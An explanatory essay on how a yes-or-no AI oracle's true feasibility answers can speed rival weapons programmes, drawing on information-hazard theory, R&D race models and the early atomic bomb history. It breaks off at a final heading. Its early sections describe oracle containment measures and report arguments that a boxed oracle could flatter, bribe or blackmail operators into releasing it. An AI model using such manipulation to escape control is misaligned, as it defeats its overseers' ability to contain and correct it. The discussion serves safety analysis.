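# Feasibility answers as a hazard: how an oracle's bare "yes, it can be done" can speed up rivals

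## What an oracle is and why its yes can be dangerous

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It cannot send an email or run a machine, so it affects the world only through what people do with its answers. A restricted-output oracle can give answers only in certain forms or up to a certain length. The most restricted version can answer only yes or no.

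Researchers proposed these limits to protect people from the system itself, since an AI that can say only one word has very little room to persuade or deceive anyone. The limits do much less to prevent harm by people who learn the answer. Suppose a government asks its oracle whether a certain new weapon is possible, the answer is yes, and word gets out. The government's rivals (here, any state, company or group that would use the weapon in a way the government wants to prevent) still have no design. But they now know that money spent looking for one need not be wasted, and they know roughly what to look for. A reply like this, which tells people whether something can be done but not how, is called a feasibility answer.

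### Why researchers wanted shorter answers

Programmers also use "oracle" for a component that a larger system consults on one kind of task, and Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguish the two senses in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. In the safety debate, an oracle is a general system, possibly far more intelligent than any person. It appealed because it might let people postpone the value alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI goals that fit human ones. A system that can affect the world only through its user seemed to need good goals less, and it could meanwhile help researchers work out how to build safer systems that act on the world directly.

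An oracle can act on the world through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfect box that lets out nothing but answers, and argue that a clever enough oracle could still flatter, bribe or blackmail its way to freedom. It could also give advice whose distant consequences include its own release. Sarma and Hay quote an earlier warning that even an unselfish operator is no safeguard, because the system can offer that operator a world without poverty or disease. In informal role-playing games, one player acted as the oracle and tried to talk the other into letting it out, and by Armstrong and O'Rourke's account the oracle players won surprisingly often. A few games are weak evidence, but they make the worry less fanciful.

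Armstrong and O'Rourke then model the worst case, in which an oracle picks one output from a set, at least one output would eventually lead to its escape, and escape earns it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle always picks an output that leads to escape, so one remedy is to remove those outputs from the set. The designers can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do any harm and permit only shorter ones, or they can approve a short list of answers in advance. (The same paper also describes a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.) The list can be as short as yes and no, and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would let the system escape.

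Sarma and Hay list restricting an oracle to yes-or-no answers among the known methods of control, alongside physical containment and resetting the system after every question. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) calls the restriction a promising strategy. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) is less optimistic about confinement as a long-term solution, but its doubts concern escape, because the system might find a flaw in its confinement or manipulate the people guarding it. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, mentions an even narrower machine that would report only that a given theorem has a proof. The entry's objection is that nobody can see how to save the world with such a machine.

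Armstrong and O'Rourke call an oracle "safe" if it cannot use its answers to get what it wants, so their dangerous message is one that serves the oracle. A yes that serves a hostile government would pass their test, and an oracle with no goals of its own could give it just as easily. They do discuss outsiders, in the case of investors who hear a prediction about a company and help make it come true, but their worry there is whether the prediction still measures anything. They set out to solve a different problem, so a proof of safety in their sense doesn't settle whether an oracle's answers could help rivals.

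### Ideas and blueprints

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by what is passed on. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" needs. He adds that sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to repeat it.

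Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer of Bostrom's terms, points out that showing you have done something tells people it can be done. People can learn much the same thing from an oracle's yes, without anybody having to do it first. The explainer also cautions that "hazard" means only a risk of harm. The harm may never come, and the information may do more good than harm on balance.

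Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had made a much stronger claim in the 1950s. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compares science to codebreaking. The most useful thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish, because some messages are, and hours spent on those are lost. Similarly, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer works on it differently and is already, in Wiener's phrase, "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener concluded that the one atomic secret America might have kept was that the bomb was possible, and that once this was public, capable scientists anywhere would need only a few years to build one.

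Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech with no measurement behind it. The codebreaking comparison is stronger because it shows where the benefit comes from. Anyone searching for something that may not exist worries both that they are looking in the wrong place and that there is nothing to find. A yes removes the second worry, which otherwise grows with each failure until the searcher, or whoever is paying, gives up.

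A stolen blueprint saves design work for people who have already decided to build. A feasibility answer saves none of that work, but it affects the earlier decision to begin and the later decisions to keep going when the first attempts fail. Guarding the blueprints therefore does nothing to contain a feasibility answer, because a state can keep every drawing secret and still reveal that the drawings exist.

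This danger partly overlaps with a third category of Bostrom's, the attention hazard, in which harm comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known. An adversary who wants to do damage has more options than it can try. If a government asked its oracle about this particular weapon, somebody there presumably thought it worth asking about, and a rival who learns of the question gets that judgement without having to work it out.

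### Five levels of feasibility answer

"It can be done" may mean several things, and some of them help a rival much more than others. It is useful to separate five levels:

1. Known science does not rule it out.
2. It can be done with stated resources by a stated date.
3. Someone has done it.
4. A named method works.
5. A key number has a given value.

The atomic bomb went through all of them, but in a different order, because the list is sorted by how much a rival learns. Physicists at the time often knew a method or a number long before anyone had built a bomb.

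In August 1939 the physicists trying to get Washington's attention could offer only a level 1 answer. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein and Szilard (1939) told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium now looked almost certain, but that a bomb was only "conceivable—though much less certain" and might be too heavy to carry by air. Even the chain reaction was less settled than they made it sound. According to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the Smyth Report, the American government's official account of the project, it was still far from possible in the summer of 1940 to decide whether a chain reaction would ever work. An answer at this level is a reason to keep reading the journals and perhaps to pay for a few experiments, but hardly a reason to build a factory.

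Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), the group of scientists who studied the uranium bomb for the government, reached level 2. Its members wrote that they had started with "more skepticism than belief", but they concluded that a bomb containing some 25 lb of active material would match 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant making enough material for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. A cabinet can weigh figures like these against the cost of bombers and the likely length of the war. That November, the American Academy Committee on Uranium (1941) also considered the chance of success, the destructive effect and the time required.

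Level 3 came on August 6, 1945, in President Truman's statement on Hiroshima, which a college library guide, TCC's *Oppenheimer and the Atomic Bomb*, reprints in full. Truman announced that a single bomb had exploded with more power than 20,000 tons of TNT, and that the United States did not intend "to divulge the technical processes of production". The government thus published the feasibility answer but held back the blueprint. Still, the statement was much more than a bare yes. Truman gave the cost (two billion dollars) and the peak workforce (125,000), named the sites, and mentioned that great quantities of material went into the plants while nothing seemed to come out, because the explosive charge was so small. A physicist could use that last remark, and Soviet leaders certainly acted on the news as a whole.

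At level 4 the answer picks out a route. The MAUD Committee recommended separating the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common one by passing a gaseous uranium compound through very fine gauze, and called the principle of the method certain. A rival with several possible methods and the money for only one or two would gain more from this than from news of a success, because he would learn which laboratories to expand and which to close. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the physicists whose memorandum set off the British work, saw danger in an even vaguer hint. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they asked for secrecy because "any rumour" that linked uranium separation with a bomb might set a German scientist thinking along the right lines. They were describing what would be named an idea hazard seventy years later. The MAUD Committee was less sure that secrecy could still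 protect much, since it thought its approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist". If it was right, a leak would have taught the Germans little about method, but would still have told them that the obvious approach was a good one.

The key number, at level 5, was the critical size, the smallest amount of separated uranium that will explode. Frisch and Peierls put it at about a pound and called it the one real uncertainty in their case. A year later the MAUD Committee was planning on 25 lb for each bomb, and still admitted some doubt about the critical size. The plant the committee had in mind would produce roughly a kilogram a day, so a one-pound bomb would take half a day's output and a 25 lb bomb about eleven days'. A rival who knows the critical size can work out how big a plant to build, or whether they can afford one.

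A yes-or-no oracle can deliver the first four levels in one word, because only its answers are restricted and the question can be as long as the asker likes. A yes to "Could Britain have the material for a uranium bomb by the end of 1943, for about £5 million?" gives a date and a cost, and a yes to "Does separation through fine gauze work well enough?" confirms a method. A rival learns nothing from overhearing the yes alone, but may learn a great deal if they also know the question. The number doesn't fit into one word, but repeated questions can find it. Each yes or no can halve the remaining range, so ten answers can pick out one value from 1,024.

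### Why a true answer does the harm

The harm from an oracle's yes depends on the answer being true, although most fears about oracles are about dishonest ones. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, partly because the damage done by falsehoods is usually obvious. Feasibility answers provide a better reason to focus on true information. A rival who believes a true yes may spend money on a search that ends in a weapon, whereas a false yes would lead the rival to waste that money on a search that cannot succeed.

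A false yes can still do harm. Frisch and Peierls did not know whether Germany was working on a bomb, but they urged Britain to start anyway because they thought it would be too late once Germany had one. A country may start a weapons programme because it believes the weapon is possible, or for fear that a rival believes it, even if the weapon is impossible. But a programme based on a false yes can't produce the weapon, however much is spent on it.

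Accuracy also determines how far rivals trust the answer. The MAUD Committee had able members and good data, but its estimates were still well out. The first bomb fell on Japan in August 1945, some twenty months after the committee's date for the material. Its figure of £5 million for a plant looks very optimistic beside the two billion dollars in Truman's statement, though that sum paid for far more than one plant. A foreign ministry that had stolen the report in 1941 would have had fair reason to doubt it, but it would have much less reason to doubt an oracle with a long record of being right. Making an oracle more truthful, which is the usual remedy for a dangerous one, therefore makes this particular hazard worse.

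## How one word changes a rival's beliefs, effort and speed

The harm a yes does depends on what the rival believed beforehand and how much they trust the oracle. Both can be expressed as probabilities, and a simple model of research then converts the rival's updated belief into years of work.

### One bit on average, ten bits for a surprise

Information theorists measure information in bits, where one bit is what you learn by seeing how a fair coin landed. A device that can only answer yes or no gives at most one bit per answer on average.

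But the two answers can carry very different amounts of information. An answer that had probability p of coming up carries −log2(p) bits, so less likely answers carry more. If a rival gives some weapon a 1 in 1,000 chance of being feasible, and the oracle never makes mistakes, a no carries about 0.0014 bits and a yes carries about 10, as much as ten coin tosses. The expected information, weighting each answer by its probability, is only 0.011 bits.

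As that last figure implies, rivals learn almost nothing from the answers to 999 in 1,000 such questions. But a government that asks its oracle about 1,000 long shots should expect about one yes, and rivals who overhear that answer learn a great deal.

The number of bits in an answer measures how surprising it is, not how much harm it can do. If the rival had thought there was a 50% chance that the weapon was feasible, a yes would carry only one bit of information, but that might still be enough to convince the rival to build a factory.

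### How far to believe the oracle

Real oracles make mistakes, so a sensible rival will discount what it hears. Its prior is the probability it gives to the weapon being feasible before it hears the answer, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a yes is if the weapon is feasible than if it isn't.

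Suppose the oracle says yes to 99% of feasible weapons and, by mistake, to 1% of infeasible ones. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 99, which turns the rival's prior odds of 1 to 999 into 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Among 100,000 such weapons, the oracle would say yes to 99 of the 100 feasible ones and to 999 of the 99,900 infeasible ones, so most of its yeses would be wrong.

If the false positive rate falls to 0.01%, the oracle still approves 99 of the feasible weapons but only about ten of the infeasible ones, so a "yes" raises the rival's posterior to about 91%. After the same answer from the less accurate oracle, the rival would still have thought the weapon probably infeasible.

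Nearly all of the change comes from the false positives. Raising the first figure from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference. So what makes a yes useful to an eavesdropper is mainly the oracle's caution about saying it, and much less its skill at spotting what is feasible. (Adding noise to the answers would weaken the evidence, at some cost to the asker.)

The rival has to know how reliable the oracle is, which could hold it back. To be reasonably confident from test results alone that an oracle wrongly approves fewer than 1 in 10,000 infeasible proposals, someone would have to test it on about 30,000 of them and find no mistakes. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to have such a record, and may learn more from watching whether the government that asked the question starts hiring physicists.

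### When a belief becomes a budget

A belief does no damage until somebody spends money on it. Suppose a rival is searching for a weapon that may be impossible. If it is feasible, the search has a constant success rate r, the chance per year of succeeding. If it is impossible, the search never succeeds. A rival that started with belief p and has found nothing after t years should now believe

p·e^(−rt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−rt)).

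The term e^(−rt) is the chance that a search for something feasible would have found nothing by time t, so the formula compares two explanations for finding nothing: bad luck and impossibility. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, use the same formula for two companies developing a product whose first stage may be impossible. They replace r with 2r during the early period, when each company would announce a success, because each then learns from the other's silence as well as from its own failures.

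Let V be the value of success and c the yearly cost of the search. The rival can expect to gain belief × r × V from another year's work and should stop when that falls below c. With r = 0.2, V = 100 and c = 2, it should stop when its belief falls below 10%.

| Belief at the start | Years of failure before giving up | Chance of success if the weapon is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | never starts | none |
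| 30% | 6.75 | 74% |
| 50% | 11 | 89% |
| 91% | 22.5 | 99% |
| 100% | never gives up | 100% |

Although the rival at 30% behaves sensibly, it has about a one in four chance of giving up too soon if the weapon is feasible. A rival that completely trusts a yes has p = 1, and the formula then gives 1 however long it has searched. The rival no longer treats failure as evidence of impossibility, so it continues until it succeeds, which takes five years on average. Wiener's codebreaker, who knows that the message isn't gibberish, is in the same position.

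Once the rival's belief passes the 10% threshold, each further doubling of the odds adds about three and a half years to how long it will keep trying without success, at this success rate and whatever its starting belief. A rival at 5% needs a likelihood ratio of just over 2 to reach the threshold, so a yes from even a bad oracle could get it to start. The rival at 1 in 1,000 needs a ratio of 111. A yes from the first oracle, with its ratio of 99, is not quite enough to make that rival start, but a yes from the second would make it start and keep trying for up to 22 years.

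These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the rival knows r. A bare yes to "is it possible at all?" leaves r open, and if r were below 0.02, so that success took more than fifty years on average, the search would lose money even for a rival that was certain of the answer. An answer that includes a date and a budget can therefore be much worse than one that only cites the laws of physics. Because a bare yes leaves r open, a rival that trusts it can still learn from years of failure that the job is harder than it thought.

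The model also fixes the pace of work, so belief affects only whether the rival starts and when it stops. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms choose how much to invest. They grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their spending and may eventually leave the race. A rival that believed the oracle's "yes" would not lose confidence in this way, so it would work faster as well as longer.

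### Which method to try

A rival who hears a bare yes learns that something can be done, but not which method works. Suppose there are eight equally likely methods, at most one of which works, and a 40% chance that none does. Each method then has a 7.5% chance of being the right one. A bare yes rules out the possibility that none works, which raises each method's chance to 12.5%. A yes that names the method raises that method's chance to 100% and lowers the others to zero.

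With the figures used above, even the small rise from 7.5% to 12.5% crosses the 10% threshold. Suppose the rival has one team, which divides its time evenly among the eight methods and can never completely rule one out. Before the yes, a year's work is worth 1.5 and costs 2, so the rival doesn't begin. After a bare yes, a year's work is worth 2.5, and the rival searches until it succeeds. This takes forty years on average because seven-eighths of the effort goes into methods that don't work. If the answer also names the method, the average falls to five years.

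In this example, the bare yes leads the rival to start a slow programme it would not otherwise have started. Learning the name of the method would shorten that programme by thirty-five years, and three more yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify it. A rival that could test methods and discard those that fail would also need much less than forty years.

### What a no does

If the rival at 30% hears a "no" and trusts it, it stops at once. If the weapon really is impossible, the asker has helped the rival, which would otherwise have spent 6.75 years and 13.5 units of money finding nothing. The rival can now spend that money on something that may work.

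Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, show how strongly competition discourages firms from sharing bad news. Two firms compete on a risky line of research that may be a dead end, with a safer but less valuable line to fall back on. A firm that finds the dead end moves quietly to the safe line and leaves its competitor to go on wasting money. The firms strictly prefer to hide what they know if the safe line has any value, however small. If it had none, they would gain nothing by keeping quiet. Secrecy also means that a firm that sees no success from anyone may abandon a line that was good all along.

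The opposite case is the Polymath Project, also described by Akcigit and Liu, in which 27 mathematicians solved a problem together on a blog in 37 days. They could all see which ideas had failed, so nobody had to try them again. A government that keeps an oracle's "no" secret denies its rivals this kind of information. But it needs to be sure the answer is right, because if the project is feasible after all, a rival that keeps searching may find a way to do it.

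A "no" can also end a programme that exists only out of fear. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes a remark of Einstein's that *Newsweek* printed in 1947. Had he known that the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he said, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Einstein was talking about whether Germany would succeed, not whether a bomb was possible, but a convincing "no" to either question would have removed his reason for acting. A leaked "no" might have calmed both sides.

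Learning that some methods don't work can prompt a rival to start searching, even as it lowers the rival's confidence that the weapon is feasible. In the earlier example of eight methods at 7.5% each, suppose the rival learns that four don't work. Its belief that the weapon is feasible falls from 60% to 43%, but the chance for each remaining method rises to 10.7%. That is above the threshold, so a rival that was doing nothing starts to search.

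### When several rivals are searching

Economists have studied news about feasibility mostly in races between companies, where the news usually comes from a competitor's success. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that such news has two opposite effects on a firm that doesn't know how hard the project is. The firm is less likely to win because it has fallen behind. But the competitor's success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm feared, or in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?" Whether the firm works harder depends on which effect is larger.

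Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, call these the competition effect and the encouragement effect, and work out when the competition effect is stronger. Their contest has two stages, and only the first might be impossible. Once someone has completed it, everyone knows that the whole project can be done, but the laggard still has to complete the first stage and then win the second. Their condition for staying in can be applied to the search figures above, with a success rate of 0.2 in the first stage, 0.1 in the second and no discounting. The leader will then carry on for any final prize above 20, but the laggard's threshold is 40. If the prize is between 20 and 40, announcing the leader's success drives the laggard out.

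A rival that hears an oracle's yes learns that the first stage can be done, but not that a competitor has already done it. This encourages the rival without also discouraging it with news that it has fallen behind. The rival may suspect that the government that asked is already at work, but an oracle's yes should still generally stimulate rivals more than news of a competitor's early success.

The discouragement is probably weak for weapons anyway, because the second country to build a bomb still gets a bomb, while the loser of a patent race may get nothing.

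Other models leave out the race. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies people who must divide their effort between a safe activity and a risky one that may never yield anything. Everyone sees everyone else's results, and there is no prize for coming first. The first breakthrough raises everyone's belief that the risky activity can succeed to 1, and they all switch to it. Until then they do too little of it, because each would like the others to do the experimenting. The paper gives the example of oil companies around an unexplored site, all of which will drill there as soon as one of them strikes oil. A public yes from an oracle would have the same effect as the first strike, without any company having to drill a dry well.

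Rivals in these models also learn from the lack of success, so secrecy about failures can make the weapon more likely to appear. If two rivals see each other's results and the winner takes everything, evidence against feasibility builds up twice as fast. Two rivals who start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the weapon is feasible then both quit after about 3.4 years instead of 6.75. If each sees only its own failures and coming second is worth as much as coming first, both continue for the full 6.75 years. The chance that at least one of them gets the weapon, if it is feasible, then rises from 74% to 93%.

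That result depends on the second prize. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, find that hiding results can increase innovation if the successful contestants share the prize. If the first to succeed takes the whole prize, hiding results only makes people worry that someone has already won. In the two-stage contest that Bimpikis and colleagues study, hiding partial progress makes it more likely that somebody finishes, but those who do finish get there sooner when progress is public.

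Choi assumed that no firm could hide a success. Song and Zhao drop that assumption, and in their model firms announce an early success, hide a later one and give up if they still haven't succeeded. A firm that succeeds late keeps quiet because it hopes its competitor is about to quit. An announcement in the model also reveals the solution, which lets both firms begin the next stage, so in that respect it is more like a leaked blueprint than a bare yes. But the hiding matters for how rivals should interpret a government's silence. Silence would mean no if governments reliably announced every yes, but if they hide some, a rival that hears nothing may give up when the answer is yes, as its competitor hoped.

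### When news makes people cut corners

A rival that speeds up may also become careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

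The risk depends on what the teams know about one another's capabilities and their own. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to keep up, and a leader that can see a close competitor does the same. Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or for everything to be public can vary. If the maximum capability and the enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67% risk when everything is public.

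These results concern news about which teams are good at building the technology, and everyone in the model already assumes that somebody will build it. A feasibility answer can still affect the race in two ways. It can bring in a team that would otherwise have stayed out, and the table shows that a third team makes things worse in every row. It can also end the useful ignorance of the first row. Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI researchers in 2013 knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which routes led there, so in effect they didn't know their own capability. If an oracle had confirmed a route, each team would have learned how capable it was.

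Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add a number for decisiveness, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state with a lead of half a point wins 73% of the time at a decisiveness of 2, and 95% of the time at 6. When luck matters a great deal, sacrificing safety does little to improve a state's chances, and states mostly don't do it. Publishing everyone's capabilities then makes the race safer than leaving each state to know only its own, because states that are far behind stop competing. Publication makes the race less safe only when decisiveness is high (above about 6 in the case they plot), because close rivals learn how close they are.

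Their reading of the atomic bomb's history suggests that news that a project is feasible can itself raise decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say how much an extra million dollars would help. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take, and their spending rose steeply. An oracle that gave a reliable critical mass would have had much the same effect within hours.

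The space race is the paper's example of public news between close competitors. The United States had a satellite programme before October 1957 but was in no hurry. After Sputnik went up, Eisenhower gave the delayed Vanguard project priority again, and an American satellite followed within four months. With missiles, the Soviet Union relied on boasting, and Khrushchev talked of turning them out "like sausages". Moscow hoped the Americans would give way, but they privately believed they were far behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the same paper chose them and sorted them by the size of the gap. Still, the missile case suggests that a rival may speed up, rather than give up, when it hears that it is losing.

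People who fall behind in a laboratory race don't seem to give up so easily either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a behavioural experiment that varied how much private risk players could take. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development.

### When openness calms a race

Some news makes a race easier to stop, such as news that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know their competitor is rational, the race cannot go beyond a definite point. A firm can safely stop there because it knows the other will see it and stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both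 may keep racing until disaster is certain.

Learning sooner what a rival is doing doesn't always help, however. When each firm suspects that the other may be the type that never stops, quicker detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in transparency can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and a larger improvement restores it.

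The firms here are reassured by learning what their rivals are doing, but an oracle's yes tells them only what is possible. A government that wants to keep its feasibility answers secret, however, will probably have to hide laboratories and budgets too, and then its rivals can't see whether it has stopped work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) argues that the longer a firm's internal capabilities stay invisible, the larger the lead it can build before anyone responds, and the more it gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly.

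A leader may also be able to persuade a rival to hold back by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models great-power competition in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact must be self-enforcing, so the laggard has to keep preferring what it receives to what it gives up. If a yes about the forbidden technology leaked, the leader would have to offer more, because the laggard would now believe it was giving up something it could have.

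## Physics results that started the bomb programmes, 1939 to 1941

Between 1939 and 1941 there was no working design for an atomic bomb to steal, but several governments began funding research that might lead to one. A handful of measurements and estimates persuaded them, and some of the most influential were wrong.

### How many neutrons?

A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it and release energy. In early 1939 physicists wanted to know whether the split also released new neutrons, and how many. A chain reaction keeps going if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must split another nucleus, which is hard to achieve because some neutrons escape and other atoms absorb some of the rest. If each releases three and a half, 29% is enough, so more neutrons can be lost without stopping the reaction.

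Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions for over five years. On February 2, 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission. In their letters and cables that spring, Szilard warned that more than one neutron per fission might lead to bombs, which would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results, and that he would cable if they decided to. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

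Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had found the same thing and were holding their papers back. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number. On March 31 his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed to help.

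Joliot refused, and one laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the agreement. His group doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and they needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than any bomb. They had also seen American press reports suggesting that the important facts were already public. Joliot later told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory likely to take up the question.

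On April 22, *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. Columbia's unpublished estimate of about two was closer but made a chain reaction look barely possible, whereas the French figure convinced many physicists that it was a real prospect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and started experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Harteck and Groth, as quoted by the history site Weapons and Warfare, promised an explosive far more powerful than any in use and an "unsurpassable advantage" to the country that used it first. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*, scientists in five countries, including France, the United States and the Soviet Union, approached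 governments that April.

None of these scientists had a bomb design. Physicists who imagined a bomb at all pictured one made of tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. The French result was about chain reactions, but within days other people were presenting it to ministries as news about a weapon.

### A bomb of one pound

Early in 1940 Frisch and Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, asked what would happen in pure uranium-235, the form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. To find the critical mass they needed the fission cross section, the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron. They had no measurement for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so they argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission, and assumed a cross section of 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). A neutron would then travel 2.6 cm on average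 before splitting a nucleus. With 2.3 neutrons per fission, a sphere would become critical at a radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm, and would weigh about 600 grams.

Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value of the critical mass as about 46 kg and traces the error in Frisch and Peierls's estimate to the cross section they used. In their calculation the critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross section, and the mass rises with the cube of the radius, so doubling the cross section divides the mass by eight. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed that their value of 10 barns was much larger than one an American group had already measured, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

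Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass of uranium-235 at 600 grams instead of 46 kg, which made the whole project look easier. They thought that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams a day. At that rate 600 grams would take six days, but 46 kg would take fifteen months. Reed still judges their analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). Frisch and Peierls had seen that fast neutrons in separated uranium-235 could make a bomb small enough to carry, which earlier discussions had missed.

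Their head of department took the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked Thomson to form a group to investigate, which became the MAUD Committee. Frisch and Peierls couldn't join because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to advise it.

### What the MAUD report changed in Washington

By the summer of 1941 the Americans had been studying uranium for nearly two years, slowly and on a small budget. In *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (2013), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian says they had concluded that a bomb was possible but extremely hard to build. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser on war research, thought physicists would be more useful working on radar. So Washington already had a yes at level 1, but no reason yet to think a bomb would matter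 in this war.

Conant and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's scientific research office, received a draft of the MAUD report in July. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the draft promised a bomb in time to affect the war, and it came from scientists whom Bush, Conant and the President trusted. Bush and Conant strengthened the government's Uranium Committee and put Fermi in charge of theory. Bush then asked the National Academy of Sciences for another review to examine the bomb's critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British results. By early 1942 a group of senior physicists and administrators had taken control of the research from the National Bureau of Standards.

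Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably have gone on merely exploring the subject if the British had not stepped in. He finds this ironic, because the Americans had been right about the difficulty and the British were "completely wrong about how easy it was". Bush first estimated the cost at 400 million dollars, a fifth of the final cost. In the search model, the British report mostly changed the Americans' estimate of the success rate. They already thought a bomb was feasible, and now they thought, too optimistically, that they could have one soon.

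The committee was also wrong about methods. It recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the alternatives, including plutonium, which the Americans later used in the Nagasaki bomb. A rival that stole the report and believed all of it would have learned that a bomb was feasible, but would have given up one of the two materials that worked.

The Soviet Union learned about the Allied work through spies, but began a full effort to build a bomb only in 1945. The most important spy, Klaus Fuchs, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists, worked alongside Peierls and passed on information about nearly everything there. But Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, suspected that his spies were double agents, so even an accurate secret report was weaker evidence for him than the same report was for Bush. By Wellerstein's account, the Soviet scientists ended up repeating the American experiments.

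The Germans had a more accurate estimate of the critical mass than either Birmingham or the MAUD Committee. An anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in spring 1942 put it at 10 to 100 kg, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), which tentatively attributes the figure to Heisenberg.

| Estimate | Uranium-235 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 0.6 kg | Britain set up a committee |
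| MAUD Committee, 1941 | about 11 kg in each bomb | The United States reorganised and expanded its work |
| Report to German Army Ordnance, 1942 | 10 to 100 kg | Germany began no crash programme |
| Modern value for a bare sphere | 46 kg | |

Only the German range contained the true value, and Germany did not start a crash programme. It had other reasons not to, but an estimate that is far too low makes a project look cheap, which helps it win approval.

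### Could graphite slow the neutrons?

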